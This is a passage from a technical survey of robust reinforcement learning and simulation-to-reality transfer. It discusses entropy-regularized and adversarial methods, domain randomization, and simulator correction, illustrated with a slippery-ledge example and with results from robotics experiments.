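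$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. SAC is a well-known algorithm of this type.

If a walker receives this bonus when choosing between the two paths, $\alpha = 1$ leads it to take the ledge 54% of the time. It then earns 0.881 when the ledge is dry and 0.687 when the ledge is wet, compared with 0.951 and 0.590 for a policy that always takes the ledge. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it takes the ledge 95% of the time and earns only 0.600 when the ledge is wet. The bonus must therefore be large to make the walker robust, and even then the walker earns less on the wet ledge than the 0.8 it could get by always taking the safe path.

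Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a general result about this effect. It concerns a policy trained with $\alpha = 1$ on a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $T$ is the length of the episode and the last term is the randomness of the next state. The maximum-entropy objective for $\bar r$ then gives a lower bound on the policy's return for the original reward $r$ under the worst dynamics in a certain set. The theorem needs a positive reward at every step, so it does not cover the ledge, which gives no reward before the goal.

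Under this set, the adversary has a budget for the whole episode. The more a change reduces the probability of transitions that were likely in training, the more of the budget it uses. The adversary can change the dynamics a lot in a few states or a little in many. This makes the set more like a limit on the number of wet steps than like a rectangular set. When actions are discrete, the budget is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. In an example with continuous states, the set includes dynamics that double the variance of the noise and shift every next state by a limited amount.

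Eysenbach and Levine do not know how this set relates to the usual KL sets, and warn that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over those. Running SAC on an ordinary reward also gives a guarantee only for a different reward, not for the one used in training. Calculating $\bar r$ requires knowing how random the dynamics are, unless they are equally random everywhere.

In their experiments, a simulated arm inserted a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm moved the hole to the worst position within a given distance. Policies trained with and without the entropy bonus nearly always succeeded when the hole moved slightly. At 1.5 and 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that both failed. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes to the hole, while the other had learned only one. Experiments on related tasks compared SAC with TD3, which differ in more than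 the entropy bonus. A better-controlled test moved a puck mid-episode and varied only $\alpha$ in training. Only the policy with the largest $\alpha$ coped with the larger moves.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, give an exact equivalence for a different set. Regularization means subtracting a penalty from the objective, and the entropy bonus is one example. They show that penalizing the policy alone is equivalent to planning for uncertain rewards with known dynamics. Uncertain dynamics require a penalty that also depends on the values. If the rewards in each state can change by up to $\alpha_r$ and the transition probabilities by up to $\alpha_P$, both measured as Euclidean distances, then the robust value of a policy satisfies

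$$V(s) = \big[\text{ordinary update of } V\big](s) - \|\pi_s\|\,\big(\alpha_r + \gamma\,\alpha_P\,\|V\|\big).$$

The length $\|\pi_s\|$ of the vector of action probabilities is 1 for a deterministic policy and 0.71 for a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability, so the penalty favours mixed policies. The result covers $s$-rectangular balls and can be adapted to other distances by changing the norm.

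The formula makes robust planning much faster. In a grid of 25 cells, evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with a general-purpose solver that searched for the minimum at every update. But the updates are guaranteed to converge only if $\alpha_P$ is less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|S|})$. For 100 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is about 0.001, while the change from the dry ledge to the wet one has length 0.127 at each step.

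The penalty is also too cautious because the ball includes changes after which the probabilities no longer add up to 1. The penalty therefore grows with the size of the values even when every state has the same value and no real change in the dynamics could reduce the return.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a formula for the worst case in a KL set. Their method, RAPO, replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number $\lambda$:

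$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_{\text{nom}}) \le \sigma} \sum_{s'} P(s')V(s') = \max_{\lambda > 0}\Big\{ -\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{s'} P_{\text{nom}}(s')\,e^{-\lambda V(s')} - \frac{\sigma}{\lambda} \Big\}.$$

The worst distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-\lambda V(s')}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger $\lambda$ moves more probability to low-value next states, and the right $\lambda$ makes the KL divergence from the nominal distribution equal to the budget $\sigma$.

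On the last step of the ledge, success is worth 1, a fall is worth 0, and the nominal chance of falling is 0.01. With $\sigma = 0.144$, the best $\lambda$ is 2.40. This value multiplies the odds of falling by 11, which raises the chance of falling to 0.1 and lowers the average value to 0.9. At the first step, success is worth only 0.656 in the worst case, so the same shift requires $\lambda = 3.65$. The best $\lambda$ therefore depends on the state and action, and searching for it separately each time would be slow.

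RAPO trains an adversarial network to predict $\lambda$. Unlike RARL's adversary, this network applies no forces. It affects only the values from which the policy learns. RAPO also keeps an ensemble of simulators with different physical parameters and repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy in the nominal simulator.
2. For each state and action, sample next states from the ensemble and use the predicted $\lambda$ to calculate a pessimistic value.
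3. Update the policy with PPO, using these values.
4. Score each simulator by the average value of the next states it produces, and give low-scoring simulators more weight in the next round.

The fourth step uses the same exponential formula with a separate KL budget. This step is a smoother version of EPOpt's rule, which discards every episode above the cutoff.

Kim and Sreenath argue that adversaries and sampled environments leave blind spots, while the formula covers the entire KL set. However, that set contains only next states that the nominal distribution allows, and a deterministic simulator allows just one. RAPO therefore has to take its alternatives from the ensemble, and the formula can only change how much weight each one gets. If no simulator in the ensemble produces a certain kind of fall, this reweighting cannot prepare the policy for it.

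The main test used Walker2d. Kim and Sreenath scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal value in steps of 0.1, with five random seeds. The training range was 0.8 to 1.2. Inside this range, RAPO's return was about the same as ordinary PPO's. Outside it, PPO's return collapsed and RAPO's declined only modestly. Sweeps on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, which also changed one parameter at a time, gave similar results, although Hopper was more sensitive to all the changes. Raising friction above its normal value made no difference on any of the four bodies, so those tests were easy.

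Removing either the adversarial network or the reweighting of simulators made the Walker2d policy less robust, and removing both caused the steepest losses. The network's benefit is puzzling because the network is meant to be a fast approximation to a numerical search for $\lambda$, and the version without it ran that search directly. Kim and Sreenath attribute the worse result to stopping the search early. But $\lambda$ is a single number that bisection can find quickly, and the published algorithm for full RAPO also includes a bisection step. The network may help for some other reason, such as making training smoother.

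In a harder simulated task, a quadrotor had to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m, and the test doubled both limits and the random disturbances. RAPO's average tracking error rose from 7.6 to 9.4 cm, while PPO's rose from 7.5 to 18.2 cm. These errors exclude crashes, which ended 40% of PPO's episodes and none of RAPO's. Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but they report rates of 12% and 16% for two other methods, which are impossible with 20 episodes. If RAPO had no crashes in 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

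### Learning robustly from fixed data

All of these methods except the tabular planner of Derman and colleagues generate new episodes during training, which offline reinforcement learning does not allow. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies offline learning from two datasets, a small one from the target environment, such as a real robot, and a large one from a source environment with different dynamics, such as an imperfect simulator. Most earlier work tried to keep the source data from misleading the policy about the target. Qiao and colleagues also want the policy to cope if the target changes after training, for example as the robot's joints wear out.

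They first showed that this second problem can be severe. They trained a hopper with an existing method and then restricted its joints by three different amounts. Its score fell by 18%, 41% and 72% when it had trained on the full target dataset, and by 56%, 77% and 87% when it had trained on a tenth of that data. The policy trained on less target data had apparently fitted the dynamics of that sample too closely.

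Their robust Bellman operator treats the two datasets differently. For a transition from the target data, it uses the ordinary update, restricted to actions that occur in the data. For a transition from the source data, it replaces the value of the observed next state $s'$ with the lowest value within a distance $\rho$:

$$r + \gamma \min_{\|\bar s - s'\| \le \rho}\; \max_{a'} Q(\bar s, a').$$

$Q(\bar s, a')$ is the estimated return after taking action $a'$ in state $\bar s$. The radius $\rho$ must cover both kinds of change. If the source and target next states can differ by 0.3 and $\rho$ is 0.5, a margin of 0.2 remains for changes after deployment. For changes within that margin, the theory guarantees that the policy achieves at least its estimated value. A larger $\rho$ gives more protection but makes the estimates more pessimistic.

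Qiao and colleagues derive this operator from a Wasserstein set, which limits the average distance that probability moves. The minimum over nearby states instead limits the distance of every individual move. This limit suits a motor that is slightly weak at every step. On the ledge, however, a 9% higher chance of a long fall is a small average move but a large individual one, so $\rho$ would have to be as large as the fall to cover it.

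The practical algorithm, DROCO, trains several models of the target dynamics and takes the lowest value among their predicted next states, instead of using a fixed radius. This avoids needless caution where the models agree, but it also removes the margin for error there. Models trained on the same small dataset could agree and still be wrong about the effect of a worn joint.

On one HalfCheetah task, DROCO scored 67.4 in the unchanged environment and 54.4 under the mildest joint restriction. OTDF, an earlier method, started higher, at 79.6, but lost more than half its score under the same restriction, which left it at least 14 points behind DROCO.

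### Changes that the training never produced

A method can handle the disturbances it was trained on and still fail under a different change. DROCO's source data for HalfCheetah included restricted joints but no changes in body shape. The mildest change in shape lowered its score by 42%, compared with 19% for the mildest joint restriction. The two changes may not be equally severe, but Qiao and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the lack of shape changes in the source data.

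Policies can be robust to some changes they did not encounter in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper policy with varied friction, damping and inertia but a fixed torso mass of 6. The policy worked across a wide range of other masses, although the range was narrower than when training also varied mass. In the RARL experiments, the adversary pushed only the feet of Hopper and Walker2D, and the policies still tolerated changes in torso mass. A push on the foot and a heavier torso both disturb the robot's balance, so the same corrections may help with both.

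Preparing for one change can also make another more harmful. A policy trained against an adversary that controls only the ledge's slipperiness learns to take the long path. Suppose the ledge stays dry in deployment, but a rockfall blocks the long path 40% of the time and ends the episode with no reward. The long path then has an expected return of 0.48, compared with 0.951 for the ledge. The robust policy has a regret of 0.471, while a policy trained without an adversary takes the ledge and has no regret.

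## Training across many simulated dynamics

RARL and EPOpt focus on the conditions in which a policy does worst. Domain randomization is a simpler method that trains one policy across simulators with randomly drawn physical parameters and maximizes the average return, with no extra weight on the bad cases. Roboticists rely on it heavily, and *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a simulator for robot learning with built-in tools for it.

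### What to draw, and when

Let $\mu$ be a list of physical parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients, and let $P_\mu$ be the dynamics they produce. With draws from a distribution $\rho$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[\, J_{P_\mu}(\pi) \,\big].$$

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw $\mu$ from $\rho$ at the start of an episode.
2. Run the policy for the whole episode with these values fixed.
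3. Update the policy with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

Developers usually draw each parameter separately from a range. For example, *GOTT* (2026), which trains robot hands to handle objects, multiplies an object's mass by 0.5 to 3 and the stiffness of the robot's motors by 0.5 to 2, drawing new values at every reset. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to language models that use software tools, with random tool errors in place of mismatched motors.

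On the ledge, the range alone decides what the policy does. If the slip probability $p$ is uniform between 0 and $b$, the short path has an average return of

$$\frac{1}{b}\int_0^b (1-p)^5\, dp = \frac{1-(1-b)^6}{6b}.$$

With $b = 0.1$ this is 0.781, so the learner takes the long path, which is worth 0.8. With $b = 0.08$ it is 0.820, as in the EPOpt example, so the learner takes the ledge. Both ranges include the dry ledge at $p = 0.01$, but a learner trained on the wider range avoids it.

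The timing of the draws matters too. With $b = 0.09$, the short path is worth 0.8002 with one draw per episode, just enough to make it the better choice, but only $0.955^5 = 0.794$ with a new draw at every step, which is too little. One draw per episode also makes early steps informative about later ones, which a policy with memory can use.

### Pushing and trotting

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm in simulation to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters, many over wide ranges. Each link's mass ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and each joint's damping from a fifth to twenty times. They made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently when given the same commands.

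| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No memory, but sees the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, trained without randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly helped. The evidence for memory is weaker, because 25 successes in 28 trials and 8 in 12 could differ by chance.

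Peng and colleagues also trained policies with memory while keeping one parameter fixed at a time. Fixing the time between actions, which stood in for delays in the real controller, lowered success on the real arm to 29%. Fixing the puck's friction lowered it to 48%, and fixing the arm's masses lowered it to 64%. Removing sensor noise, a change in observations rather than dynamics, lowered it to 25%.

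In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that adding randomness to training was not enough to make controllers work on Minitaur, a four-legged robot. They trained three groups of controllers to trot in simulation and ran the best three from each group on the robot. Controllers trained in a basic simulator did well in simulation but poorly on the robot, with or without random pushes during training. The third group, trained with random pushes in an improved simulator, performed about equally well in simulation and on the robot. The improved simulator had a more accurate motor model and a delay between commands and sensor readings, which the basic one had set to zero. Controllers trained without either improvement failed on the robot.

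The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites this result as showing that randomizing the dynamics was not enough by itself. The comparison did not test this directly, because the second group trained with random pushes, not random parameters. The survey's reading is still reasonable, since Tan and colleagues found that the two had similar effects. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a more recent project with another four-legged robot, also had serious trouble with transfer until it added a learned model of the motors.

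Randomization improved Minitaur's real-world performance once the simulator was good enough. In simulated tests, it reduced both the variation in returns and their mean. Randomization is supposed to maximize the average return, but these tests changed one parameter at a time and left the others at their normal values, so most of them stayed close to the environment in which the controllers without randomization had trained. Tan and colleagues concluded that developers should randomize only when necessary, and they kept the ranges narrow for the parameters they had measured. They varied mass by 20% and inertia, which they had only estimated, by 50%.

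### Ranges that grow during training

Hand-picked ranges can go out of date. OpenAI used them to train a robot hand to turn a block, and the policy averaged 18.8 successes in a row. After changes to the physical setup, the same policy averaged 4.0.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, which starts from a single simulator with calibrated values and widens each range by a rule:

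1. Pick a parameter at random and set it to the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw the others as usual.
2. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
3. After enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the end inward.

Ordinary training on draws from the current ranges continues alongside these tests.

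This rule replaces many choices with a few thresholds, which can matter just as much. Suppose the range on the ledge starts at $p = 0.01$ and widens while the return at its upper end is above 0.7. The upper end stops at 0.069, where the short path is worth 0.7, and the learner stays on the ledge. With a threshold of 0.6, the upper end passes 0.09 and the learner switches to the long path. The range then widens without limit, because the long path is worth 0.8 however slippery the ledge becomes.

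OpenAI compared the two kinds of randomization on the block task, where a perfect score is 50 successes in a row. The simulated tests used the manually chosen randomization ranges, and each policy had ten trials on the real robot hand.

| Ranges | Training time | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, narrow | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
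| Automatic, medium | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, wide | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, widest | Longer, with more computers | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days. The automatic one did far better on the real hand, although it scored slightly lower in simulation. The other rows are weaker evidence of the effect of wide ranges, because the policies with wider ranges also trained for longer.

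The best Rubik's Cube policy, using a cube with built-in sensors, averaged 26.8 of the 43 moves needed for a full scramble and completed the scramble in two of ten trials. A full scramble is as hard as solving the cube. The second-best policy averaged 17.8 moves, although its randomization ranges were only about 1% narrower per parameter. More training or chance is more likely to explain that difference than the width of the ranges.

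Gradual growth also makes learning easier. New policies that OpenAI trained on the final ranges from the beginning learned more slowly, and the widest ranges took longest. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, found a more extreme case when they trained an arm to push a box with an unknown centre of mass while randomizing 17 parameters. None of the ten policies trained on the full ranges from the start learned anything useful. Their success rate on the real arm was 0%, compared with 13% for policies trained without randomization.

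Their own method, DORAEMON, succeeded in 60% of real attempts, and automatic domain randomization in 27%. DORAEMON looks for the broadest distribution, measured by entropy, under which the policy still succeeds in at least a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\max_{\pi,\,\rho}\; \mathcal{H}(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success}) \ge \alpha.$$

The method predicts success under a slightly broader distribution by reweighting episodes it has already run, so it needs no separate tests at the ends of each range. Tiboni and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which leaves room for some dynamics that no policy could handle, such as a slope too steep for a cart's motor. The definition of success determines how much performance the method gives up. In a simulated hopper test, returns fell about as far as the success threshold allowed.

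### Language models as range designers

A developer still has to decide which parameters to vary and what values are plausible. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used the language model GPT-4 to make these choices. They first tested a policy trained without randomization, changing one parameter at a time to find the values at which it still worked. GPT-4 then chose which parameters to randomize and picked ranges within those limits. Ma and colleagues tested the resulting policies on a real four-legged robot with a target speed of 2 metres per second. All the policies in this table were trained with the same reward function.

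| Source of the ranges | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, within the tested limits | 1.66 |
| The full tested limits | 1.43 |
| Human designers | 1.35 |
| No randomization | 1.21 |
| Random choice within the tested limits | 0.98 |
| GPT-4, without the tested limits | 0.09 |

Without the limits, 15 of GPT-4's 16 sets of ranges produced jerky and dangerous movement, which Ma and colleagues scored as zero. But choosing ranges at random within the limits did worse than not randomizing, so GPT-4 seems to have contributed some physical common sense. For instance, it kept the robot's bounciness low because the task did not involve bouncing.

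*DexSim2Real* (Zeng, 2026) uses a model that can interpret images to score how realistic simulated pictures look compared with real ones. It then favours simulation parameters with high scores while keeping some variety. This makes sense for lighting and texture, but a picture is weak evidence about friction or mass.

Much current work is less elaborate. *ADEPT* (2026) still widens its ranges when the success rate passes a threshold. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) randomizes only a few parameters over wide ranges because that is easier to tune. He and Xu describe the choice of ranges as "largely empirical".

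### When the average protects against one environment

Chen and colleagues prove that a good average return across simulated environments can guarantee a good return in the real world, even though the real world is only one environment. They treat the simulator as a set of $M$ decision processes, one of which is the real environment, and assume that training finds the policy with the highest average return over the set.

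Suppose some policy has a regret of at most $C$ in each of the $M$ environments in the set. Its average regret is then at most $C$. The trained policy's average return is at least as high, so its average regret is also at most $C$ and its total regret is at most $MC$. Because regret is never negative, the trained policy's regret in the real environment cannot exceed that total. For example, with one dry ledge and one wet one, the trained policy takes the long path, and all its regret falls on the dry ledge, where it is twice the average.

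A policy needs memory to have a small $C$. In Grand-Clément's corridor, when one side always works and the other always fails, a robot that remembers its first crossing loses at most one reward in total, while the losses of a robot without memory can keep growing. Chen and colleagues construct such a policy for $M$ environments, provided that any two of them differ clearly somewhere. The policy visits the states where the environments differ, rules out the environments that don't match what it observes, and then acts optimally for the one that remains.

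Such exploration must not do lasting harm, so Chen and colleagues assume that a policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average. Without this assumption, regret can grow in proportion to the episode length $H$, the worst possible rate. The ledge violates the assumption because a fall ends the episode.

When the environments differ clearly, regret grows only with powers of $\log H$. When some are nearly identical, the bound is of the order of

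$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

The loss per step therefore approaches zero as episodes get longer, but the episodes may have to be very long. With ten environments, $D = 10$, rewards of at most 1 and constants left out, the bound drops below the largest possible loss only after about 1.7 million steps, while Peng and colleagues' training episodes had 100 steps.

A continuous range contains infinitely many environments, so the chance of drawing exactly the real one is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the policy's value changes smoothly near the real environment, which gives a bound inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. If "close" means that every parameter falls in the right tenth of its range, this probability is 1% for two parameters and $10^{-95}$ for 95. The theory explains why memory is useful and why wide ranges have a drawback,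 but it gives no useful guarantee for a system like Peng and colleagues' arm.

### How randomization fails

Training on a range of simulated dynamics that includes those of the real environment can be as unhelpful as training on a range that excludes them. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained policies to control a simulated pendulum and tested them on a second one that stood in for the real pendulum. The second pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while both values were 1.0 in the nominal simulator.

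| Parameters used in training | Return on the second pendulum |
|---|---|
| Nominal values | −771 |
| Within 50% of nominal, which excludes the true mass | −764 |
| Anything from 0.3 to 3.0, which includes the true values | −749 |
| Estimates from 50 measured runs | −337 |

Standard SAC policies use only the current state, so they could not distinguish one pendulum from another and had to use a compromise behavior for all of them. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' result, which requires memory. The widest range also included pendulums that the motor could hardly move, and training may have been too short for such a varied task. When Rizvi and Tomar moved the second pendulum's parameters further from the nominal values, a wider range did help the policies trained without measurements.

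*ZEST* (2026), which trains robots in athletic skills, warns that too much variety can also make a policy's movements too conservative or too aggressive. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important parameters first and randomizing only what remains uncertain.

Some parameters are not worth varying. In the bicycle project, randomizing the motors' control gains had no clear benefit. Other parameters should not be varied independently of each other. Static friction is normally at least as high as sliding friction, so the project samples sliding friction first and uses that value as the lower limit for static friction.

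Other errors remain however wide the ranges are, because the simulator has no parameter for them. For example, no choice of mass or friction could have given Minitaur's basic simulator a delay between command and response. OpenAI added models of delay and motor slack, and used randomly generated neural networks to apply forces that might account for effects still missing from the simulator.

A policy can work on a real robot even when its training simulator leaves out some of the physics. Ma and colleagues trained their robot to balance on a yoga ball in a simulator that could not accurately represent the ball's softness and bounce. In the lab, loosely tethered to a person, the robot stayed on a real ball for 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 seconds in simulation, where the randomized conditions were harsher.

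Testing a policy within its training range gives little evidence of how it will perform outside that range. In *GzDRL* (2026), a drone balancing a pendulum scored 643 after training with parameters varied by up to 10%, compared with 440 after training with fixed parameters. The test episodes also had randomized dynamics, which favoured the policy trained with varied parameters. Developers can hold some parameter values back from training and test on those, but this only covers parameters that the simulator includes.

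It can be hard to tell whether a test on a real robot falls within the training range. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, and their policy still succeeded in 91% of trials. The packet reduced the puck's friction, possibly to a value used in training, but the simulator had no parameter for the crisps moving around inside the packet.

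## Correcting the simulator with deployment data

Domain randomization leaves the simulator's errors in place and trains the policy to tolerate them. A developer who has data from the deployment environment can instead try to reduce those errors. The oldest method is system identification, which adjusts the simulator's parameters until it reproduces what the real system did.

In the ledge example, the only parameter is the slip probability, and the natural estimate is the fraction of logged steps that ended in a slip. Suppose the true probability is 0.1. A policy trained in the fitted simulator wrongly takes the ledge if the estimate is below 0.044, which happens 12% of the time with 20 logged steps and 2% with 100. Collecting 100 steps leads to about ten falls.

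### Errors that no parameter can fix

System identification helped with Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum because the simulator had parameters for the two things that were wrong, mass and length. Simulators often lack the parameters needed to correct their errors. According to He and Xu, the hardest errors are structural, meaning they are in the simulator's equations rather than its parameters. Fitting the parameters can then do harm, because false values may compensate for the missing physics. For example, a simulator without motor delays might match one recorded movement best with joints that are too heavy, and then get other movements wrong.

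One remedy is to learn the part that the simulator is missing. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, using a neural network in place of the formula for its motors, and kept the rest of the physics. According to He and Xu, policies trained in this simulator worked on the real robot without further training and could get it back on its feet after a fall.

SimOpt, which Yevgen Chebotar and colleagues introduced the same year, keeps the simulator's equations and adjusts the distribution of its parameters until simulated runs match runs on the real robot. It needs recorded motion from the real robot but no reward measurements. BayRn, a later method by Fabio Muratore and colleagues, searches for the parameter distribution whose policy earns the highest reward on the real robot, without trying to match simulated runs to real ones.

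### Learning a correction to the actions

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, learn a correction for a whole robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid, which has 23 controlled joints. The method has four steps:

1. Train policies in simulation to imitate human movements, run them on the real robot, and record the states and actions.
2. Start the simulator from a recorded state and replay the recorded actions. Train a second network to adjust each action so that the simulated robot moves as the real one did, with a penalty for large adjustments.
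3. Freeze this network, build it into the simulator, and continue training the original policy there.
4. Run the policy on the real robot without the correction.

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, for example, the network learns to weaken the leg commands. The simulated robot then fails to jump, like the real one, and the policy has to find a movement that works with weak motors. Gao and colleagues also tried skipping the third step and calculating compensated actions directly. This produced larger errors than no correction, because it corrected one action at a time and took the robot into states the network had not learned about.

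A correction to the actions can reproduce only changes that some joint command could cause, so it cannot reproduce a gust of wind that pushes the robot sideways in mid-jump.

Gao and colleagues first used two other simulators, IsaacSim and Genesis, as stand-ins for the real world. When they replayed one second of IsaacSim actions in the training simulator, the average position error was 80.8 mm. Fitting the robot's mass, centre of mass and joint controller settings reduced it only to 77.6 mm, while ASAP reduced it to 37.9 mm. The error that remained after fitting was probably structural, since both simulators modelled the same robot.

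The next table gives the tracking error, in millimetres, after further training with each correction. "Learned next state" is a network that corrects the simulator's predicted state instead of the action.

| Correction | Easy motions, Genesis | Hard motions, Genesis | Hard motions, IsaacSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 175 | 148 |
| System identification | 127 | 186 | 165 |
| Learned next state | 168 | 190 | 137 |
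| ASAP | 125 | 129 | 129 |
| No change of simulator | 97.5 | 116 | 116 |

System identification did nearly as well as ASAP on easy motions in Genesis, but worse than no correction on hard ones. ASAP was not the best on every measure. For hard motions in IsaacSim, its body-pose error, ignoring where the robot stood, was 56.5 mm, compared with 51.6 mm without correction.

On the real robot, ASAP lowered the tracking error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a basketball celebration that was not in the data used to train the correction. These tests compared ASAP only with the original policy, so they do not show whether system identification would have done as well.

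### Fitting a distribution to logged data

Offline domain randomization needs no new runs, only transitions that someone has already logged. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, study a version that fits a Gaussian distribution $\rho$ over the simulator's parameters $\mu$. It chooses the distribution that makes the $N$ logged transitions most likely:

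$$\max_{\rho}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\big[ P_\mu(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \big].$$

The policy then trains on draws from $\rho$, as in ordinary domain randomization.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that as the log grows, the mean of $\rho$ converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. They assume that:

- the real environment is one of the possible simulators, and the logged transitions are independent samples from it;
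- the parameters lie in a bounded region, and the transition probabilities are bounded and change continuously with the parameters;
- every logged transition has at least some fixed, positive probability under every distribution the fit considers;
- only the true parameters, with no spread, reproduce the true transition probabilities.

These conditions give convergence in probability. A further limit on how fast the log-likelihood can change with $\rho$ gives convergence with probability 1.

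The last condition on the list fails in the ledge example. If $p$ is 0.05 in half the simulators and 0.15 in the other half, the chance of a slip at any one step is 0.1, the same as if $p$ were 0.1 in all of them. The formula scores each transition separately, so no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. But training keeps one draw of $p$ for a whole episode, so the short path has an average value of 0.609 in the first case and 0.590 in the second. The condition is easier to meet when different parameters lead to visibly different next states.

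A fitted distribution also has a better guarantee than a uniform one. In Chen and colleagues' argument, regret in the real environment is at most $M$ times the average over $M$ equally weighted simulators. If the fitted distribution gives the real environment a weight of $\alpha$, this factor becomes $1/\alpha$. With ten simulators and $\alpha = 0.5$, the factor falls from 10 to 2. For large $M$ and episode length $H$, and leaving out constants, the bounds are:

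| Candidate simulators | Uniform randomization | Fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different from each other | $M^3 \log(MH)$ | $M^2 \log(MH)$ |
| Possibly almost identical | $\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$ | $\sqrt{M H \log(MH)}$ |

The improvement applies once the log is large enough, but the theorem does not give the required size. The bounds are also looser than necessary when the fit is very good. With rewards between 0 and 1, comparing the trained policy directly with the best policy for the real environment shows that its regret is at most $H(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.99$ and 100 steps, this limit is about 1, regardless of the number of simulators.

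In practice, the spread can shrink while the mean is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus to DROPO, an earlier algorithm of this kind. In a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses, the bonus reduced the error in the estimates from 6.19 to 1.44 kg with 20 logged runs, and from 3.35 to 2.28 kg with 40. The test did not measure the returns of policies trained with these estimates.

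If no parameter setting matches the real physics, more data leads only to the simulator's best fit, and the only bound on the remaining loss comes from the simulation lemma.

### Accurate predictions and useful simulators

All these methods are designed to make the simulator's predictions match the data, but the best match does not necessarily produce the best policy. In ASAP, the correction trained on 1.5-second stretches replayed motions most accurately, but the one trained on 1-second stretches produced the best policy.

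The ledge is a more extreme case. Suppose 1% of logged steps are on the wet ledge, and a simulator models the ledge as dry but is perfect everywhere else. Its average error in total variation distance is only 0.0009, yet it overestimates the short path by 0.361. A policy trained in this simulator will take that path because of the error.

Dann and colleagues therefore propose choosing the simulator $\hat P$ that minimizes the largest error in any policy's return:

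$$\min_{\hat P}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big| J_{P'}(\pi) - J_{\hat P}(\pi) \big|,$$

where $P'$ is the real dynamics. The inner maximum is hard to calculate, so they replace it with an upper bound. They imagine an environment with the real dynamics in which the reward at each step is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next states. If the value function is Lipschitz with constant $L$, the largest error in return is at most $\gamma L$ times the best return in that environment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then look for the policy that encounters the most simulator error.

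The resulting method cycles through training a network to measure the simulator's errors, updating the simulator to reduce them, and collecting new data with a policy that seeks them out. The upper bound only partly follows the original idea, because it also counts errors that don't affect return. In the room with the television, a simulator without the static would be wrong at every step, so the policy would keep collecting data there for no benefit.

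Dann and colleagues tested prediction accuracy on five simulated control tasks, starting from data that under-represented difficult events such as ground contact. Their method reduced the error in the difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary fitting, but on the pendulum task the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076. Their method also collected new data, while ordinary fitting used only the initial data, so the new data may account for much of the gain.

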